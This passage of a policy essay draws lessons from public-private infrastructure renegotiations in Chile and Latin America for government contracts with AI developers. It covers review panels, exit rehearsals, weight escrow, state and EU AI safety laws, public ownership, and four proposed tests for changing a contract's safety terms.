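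Chile instead set up a permanent panel of independent legal and engineering experts, which Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2020) describe in *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*. The panel hears disputes in public and makes a recommendation within 30 days. The parties accept it in about 40% of cases, and the rest go to arbitration, where the recommendation counts as evidence. The panel also gives an opinion on whether large renegotiations are fair. If the parties agree on extra works, the government has to put them out to tender and the existing operator can't bid, which removes much of the profit from reopening the contract.

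Colombia publishes its contract conditions online. Colombia and Peru introduced a freeze period, usually about three years, during which the government refuses to renegotiate. Mexico's law forbids changes to how a contract divides risks between the two sides.

One remedy is a contract that ends once the operator has collected a set amount of revenue. Bidders for a toll road state the total revenue they need, and the lowest figure wins. Suppose the winner asks for 100. Ignoring interest, the concession lasts 20 years if the road earns 5 a year, and 25 years if traffic is low and it earns only 4. The operator gets its 100 in both cases, so low traffic gives it little reason to ask for help. The government can also buy the road back at a price that is easy to calculate. If the operator has collected 60, the price is 40, minus what the operator saves on maintenance.

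Two American highways had fixed-term contracts and ran into the problems this design avoids. The Dulles Greenway in Virginia got a quarter of its forecast traffic, and the state eventually extended the contract by 20 years. In California, the contract for State Route 91's toll lanes prevented the state from widening the free lanes beside them. Drivers sat in traffic for years while the two sides argued about what the operator's future profits were worth. A county authority then bought the toll lanes, which had cost $130 million to build, for $207.5 million.

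### What happened after the reforms

Chile has the best figures. The table shows the value of renegotiations as a share of the initial investment. The first two rows cover only construction, while the last two also cover the first eight years of operation.

| Chilean concessions | Number | Value of renegotiations |
|---|---|---|
| All transport, before the 2010 reform | 44 | 27.6% |
| All transport, after the 2010 reform | 25 | 0.9% |
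| Highways with a fixed term | 20 | 57.2% |
| Highways with a revenue-based term | 15 | 6.1% |

Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the reforms caused the fall. They also invented this kind of auction, so they are assessing their own idea. Chile began using revenue-based contracts routinely in 2007, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the 2010 law. Still, the fall is so large that better luck or easier projects probably don't explain all of it.

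During the pandemic, the operator of Santiago's airport lost most of its passengers and demanded a longer contract. The public works ministry refused, even though the operator threatened international arbitration. *De nuevo renegociando las concesiones* (Bitran, 2021) says the new law had explicitly ruled out compensation for unforeseen events of this kind. *Salvando las concesiones de los concesionarios* (Engel) adds that operators had fought this reform and then wanted the state to take on risks the law assigned to them.

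Chile hasn't solved the problem for all public works. Bitran reports that a renegotiation raised the investment in the Chacao bridge by more than 30%, because politicians had rushed to award the contract before the engineering was ready.

The results elsewhere are much less clear. Between 1993 and 2010, Colombia renegotiated 21 of its 25 road concessions, a total of 430 times. This cost the government an average of $267 million per concession, about the same as the average concession's initial value. Peru renegotiated 11 of its 19 road concessions, a total of 53 times. Guasch and colleagues say that renegotiation became less common in some of the countries that introduced reforms, but they don't name the countries or give figures. They were also writing only two or three years after Colombia and Mexico changed their laws. Across the region, they found renegotiation in 68% of all contracts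 and 78% of transport contracts.

A freeze may simply delay requests until it ends. Governments can also set aside their own safeguards. In 2009 and 2010, Peru relaxed its cost-benefit checks for selected projects because of the financial crisis.

Reform may also attract better bidders. *The company you keep* presents a model in which countries that renegotiate readily attract firms that are good at renegotiating but less good at building. If the same is true of AI, an agency known to relax its safety terms would attract developers that expect to get out of them.

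### Using these remedies for AI

In the earlier bargaining example, a provider could credibly threaten to leave because staying and complying would cost it 3. If it had posted a bond of 10 that it would lose by leaving, it would stay, and the agency could keep its disclosure condition. But the bond wouldn't stop the provider from testing less carefully, since the agency would have to prove a breach before it could collect. It also wouldn't help if the agency agreed to drop the condition for a discount. Small AI companies might struggle to get a large bond, which would leave the agency with fewer bidders.

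Chile's rule on extra works fits AI well. An agency might start with a chat assistant and later add AI agents that handle casework. If it extends its existing contract, it becomes more dependent on its provider without comparing suppliers. Holding a tender for each major new use would prevent this. Excluding the current provider from the tender, as Chile does, would probably go too far when only a few companies can do the work.

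A review panel would be most useful for conditions that mostly benefit people outside the agreement, because neither signatory has much reason to defend them. Its members would have to judge whether a new safety test is as good as the old one, and most people qualified to judge this have ties to developers. Public hearings would be harder to hold than in Chile, since test results can show people how to misuse a model, but the panel could still publish its recommendation and its main reasons.

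Revenue-based contracts work because they provide in advance for the most likely surprise, which is low traffic for a road and outdated safety tests for an AI model. An AI contract could require the developer to run whichever tests an independent institute currently recommends, up to an agreed cost, so that the parties wouldn't have to reopen the contract each time a better test appeared. However, the institute could weaken this duty by changing its recommendations, without any change to the contract, just as the Pentagon might loosen OpenAI's weapons limit by revising its own directive. Neither the government nor the developer should therefore control the institute.

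AI contracts also need safeguards at renewal. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". Before each renewal, the vendor would have to update a fact sheet on the system's training data, known limitations and bias tests. These terms work only if the agency can manage without the product. Otherwise, officials will be tempted to accept a poor test and renew.

### Making it possible to leave

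A second supplier protects an agency much better if the agency already uses it. Eyre suggests requiring agencies to buy cloud computing from several providers at once, and agencies could buy AI models the same way. An agency that checks 200,000 benefit claims a year might send 40,000 of them to a second model. Its staff would then know how the two models differ, and its security office would have approved both.

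Even so, having two suppliers doesn't protect a condition that neither of them wants. If both stopped disclosing their test results, the agency couldn't restore disclosure by switching between them. Competition can also weaken a developer's use limits, as it did when OpenAI accepted the standard that Anthropic had refused.

**Portability.** Eyre also proposes banning the fees cloud companies charge customers to move their data out, and requiring contractors to return data produced by publicly funded systems. An agency that uses AI agents would also need its instructions, test cases, stored memory and records of past decisions in a format another product can read. Some American states have lacked much more basic information. Kim and Kesari describe how Arkansas couldn't explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for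 allocating benefits, saying the formula was a vendor's trade secret.

An agency could rehearse leaving its provider once a year by switching off its main model for a week and running part of its work on the backup. This would take staff time and cause some mistakes, so it should begin with low-risk work. The agency would learn how long it actually needs to leave, and the provider would know that the agency is able to.

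**Notice of changes.** A notice period helps an agency only if it is longer than the agency needs to switch suppliers. Thirty days' notice of a change to a safety term would have been plenty for the State Department, which replaced its chatbot within days, but nearly useless to the Pentagon, which needed about seven months to switch for its classified work.

The public should get notice too. If the parties had to publish an amendment 60 days before it took effect, researchers and legislators could object while there was still time to change it. OpenAI tightened its Pentagon agreement after critics read the parts it had published. Publication doesn't let outsiders block a change. Governments will also keep some military terms secret, but few civilian contracts need that secrecy. California already posts vendor contracts online.

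A continued-service clause can require the provider to keep supplying the same model at the same price for a year after either side ends the contract. Similar arrangements keep American roads open if the operator goes bankrupt, and Makovsek and colleagues think this greatly strengthens the government's bargaining position.

However, this right can conflict with a developer's use limits. If an agency broke a ban on mass surveillance, the developer would want to cut off the agency's access immediately. The contract could let the developer suspend only the forbidden use, but an independent party would have to settle disputes quickly.

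*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests escrow arrangements, in which a third party typically holds important material and releases it if the supplier fails. The material could include safety documentation or essential model infrastructure. An agency might also want a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

But weights are only part of the service. As with an open-weight model, the agency would need its own computers and specialists. It would also have to guard the weights against theft. The filters that block dangerous requests are often separate from the weights, so the agency might have to build its own. It would have to fix new weaknesses itself, and its copy would fall behind as better models came out. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, but the Pentagon still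 depended on Anthropic for new versions. A copy is probably most useful for keeping a service running during the months it takes to switch suppliers.

### Duties in contracts and duties in law

An agency and a developer can agree at any time to drop a condition in their contract, but not a duty that the law imposes on the developer. Three laws now impose such duties on frontier developers.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to MultiState (2025), it requires developers to publish reports on their safety testing and report critical incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish detailed safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious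 incidents.

| | Contract | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the duty | The agency | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | Whatever the parties agree | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can remove the duty | The agency and the developer | State legislators, Congress or a court | State legislators, Congress or a court | EU legislators or the EU's court |
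| Start date | Set by the contract | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. SB 53 does let whistleblowers sue a company that retaliates against them, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Enforcement of this part of the law therefore doesn't depend entirely on the attorney general.

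These laws don't replace good contracts. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). It also doesn't give a benefits agency the right to inspect a model the agency has bought. The European law doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Officials can also neglect to enforce a legal duty, even though they can't formally waive it.

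Laws also change, especially before they take effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first broad AI safety bill in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows how legislators then weakened SB 53 before it passed. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed protection for whistleblowers who work as contractors, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. New York's legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $30 million, but legislators then agreed with Governor Hochul to cut the maximum to $3 million.

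Passing a law doesn't guarantee that all its duties will take effect on time. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

Not every developer wanted weaker rules. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53. These changes also happened in public, so anyone can compare the versions, which is an advantage over an unpublished contract, where outsiders may never learn that a condition existed.

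The federal government is the biggest threat to the state laws. Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel SB 53 by itself. Pillsbury notes that a federal court struck down much of a California law on election deepfakes in 2025 because federal law overrode it, but that law raised quite different issues. Congress could remove the state duties more directly, and both Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would override some of them. Although a law is harder to change than a contract, a single change can release every developer from its duties at once.

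A state could protect itself by writing the same duties into its contracts. American courts generally give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators. That freedom has limits, though, and courts might object if a state used its contracts to control what developers do for everyone else.

### Would public ownership help?

A government could also try to avoid the conflict between buyer and supplier by owning all or part of the supplier. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. At a $1 trillion valuation, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that reduced OpenAI's value by 2% would cost the government $1 billion.

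Kalash recognises this problem and proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, with little or no voting power. The ministries that buy or regulate AI would have no say over the shares. This would reduce direct pressure on testers, but the state as a whole would still benefit when the developer did well. A separate fund therefore only partly contains the new conflict of interest that a public stake creates inside the government.

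Full nationalisation would end the risk that a private developer uses the government's dependence on it to demand better terms. But the state would build, test and use the model itself, and officials whose careers depended on the project might not welcome a bad test result. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s. A nationalised project could have a separate regulator from the start, but secrecy might weaken the regulator's oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed while it was under way, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Nationalisation would also leave no outside company that could refuse a use it considered wrong.

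Bostrom prefers to keep developers private and sell their shares widely around the world. The host government would still regulate them but would promise not to nationalise them or impose special punitive taxes. Such promises could protect a developer from some kinds of political pressure. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend a developer's property rights. But strict safety rules would cost the same people money, so the regulator might face more opposition than it does now.

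A public model is a more modest option. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would offer startups and academics free or cheap access, according to Mintz (2025). Swiss public institutions went further in 2025 by releasing their own open model, Apertus. A ministry might hesitate to publish the failings of a model it had paid for, but this conflict of interest is smaller than under nationalisation because agencies can still buy from someone else. The main drawback is that public models are likely to remain well behind the best private ones.

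*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and leading companies. In Belfield's judgement, this joint project ranks above both private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and protection against misuse, while a national project ranks first on security and private projects rank first on feasibility.

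This proposal divides control inside the project more than the other ownership proposals do. One government could object if another wanted to skip a test. Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it, so no member could waive the approval requirement alone. But each member could then hold up the others by refusing to approve. The plan would eventually absorb the remaining private projects, leaving members with few other suppliers. The closest precedent, the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

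### When should a condition change?

Terms that can never change also cause problems. By 2014, more than half of India's 300-plus highway concessions were in trouble and their operators wanted to renegotiate, according to Guasch and colleagues. The government had not yet allowed any renegotiation. The policy was meant to discourage reckless bids, but many of the requests apparently came from operators that had made such bids anyway. Peru and Mexico have since rewritten their laws again. GRI Institute's *Investment radar* says the earlier rules created bottlenecks that made some projects unviable, although GRI represents an industry that benefits from looser rules.

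Conditions in AI partnerships will probably need to change more often than those in road contracts. A developer that has to repeat an outdated test wastes money, and a good result may give the agency false confidence.

Makovsek and colleagues sort the causes of renegotiation by whether they come from inside or outside the project, and whether someone brought them about deliberately. They mainly accept reopening a contract after an outside shock that nobody planned, or after a genuine change in public policy. They would not accept it to rescue a company from its own mistakes. This approach would work for AI with some additions to deal with dependence and harm to outsiders. A change to a safety term could have to pass four tests:

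- Something important has changed since signing that the party asking didn't cause and couldn't reasonably have planned for.
- The other party would still agree if it could leave at no cost.
- A reviewer who neither sells nor buys the model finds that the new term protects outsiders at least as well as the old one.
- The parties publish the change and their reasons before it takes effect.

Replacing an outdated evaluation with a better one would pass easily. Dropping the disclosure condition because leaving would have cost the agency 50 would fail the second test. Dropping it for a discount of 10 would pass the second test, because nobody forced the agency to agree, but fail the third, because outsiders lost 15.

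The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept any lawful use would fail the second test, since Anthropic refused even under threat. The government could reasonably insist that elected leaders be free to change military policy, and they still would be, because the Pentagon could look for another supplier. But it couldn't punish Anthropic's other business to get the change.

The second test is the hardest to apply because each side will describe what it would have done in whatever way suits it. A rehearsed exit would provide some evidence. If an agency has shown that it can leave within two weeks and still agrees to a change, dependence on the developer is unlikely to be the reason. In an emergency, such as when a required test turns out to leak dangerous information, the parties may not have time for a review. They could suspend the condition for 30 days, after which it would return automatically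 unless the reviewer had approved a replacement.
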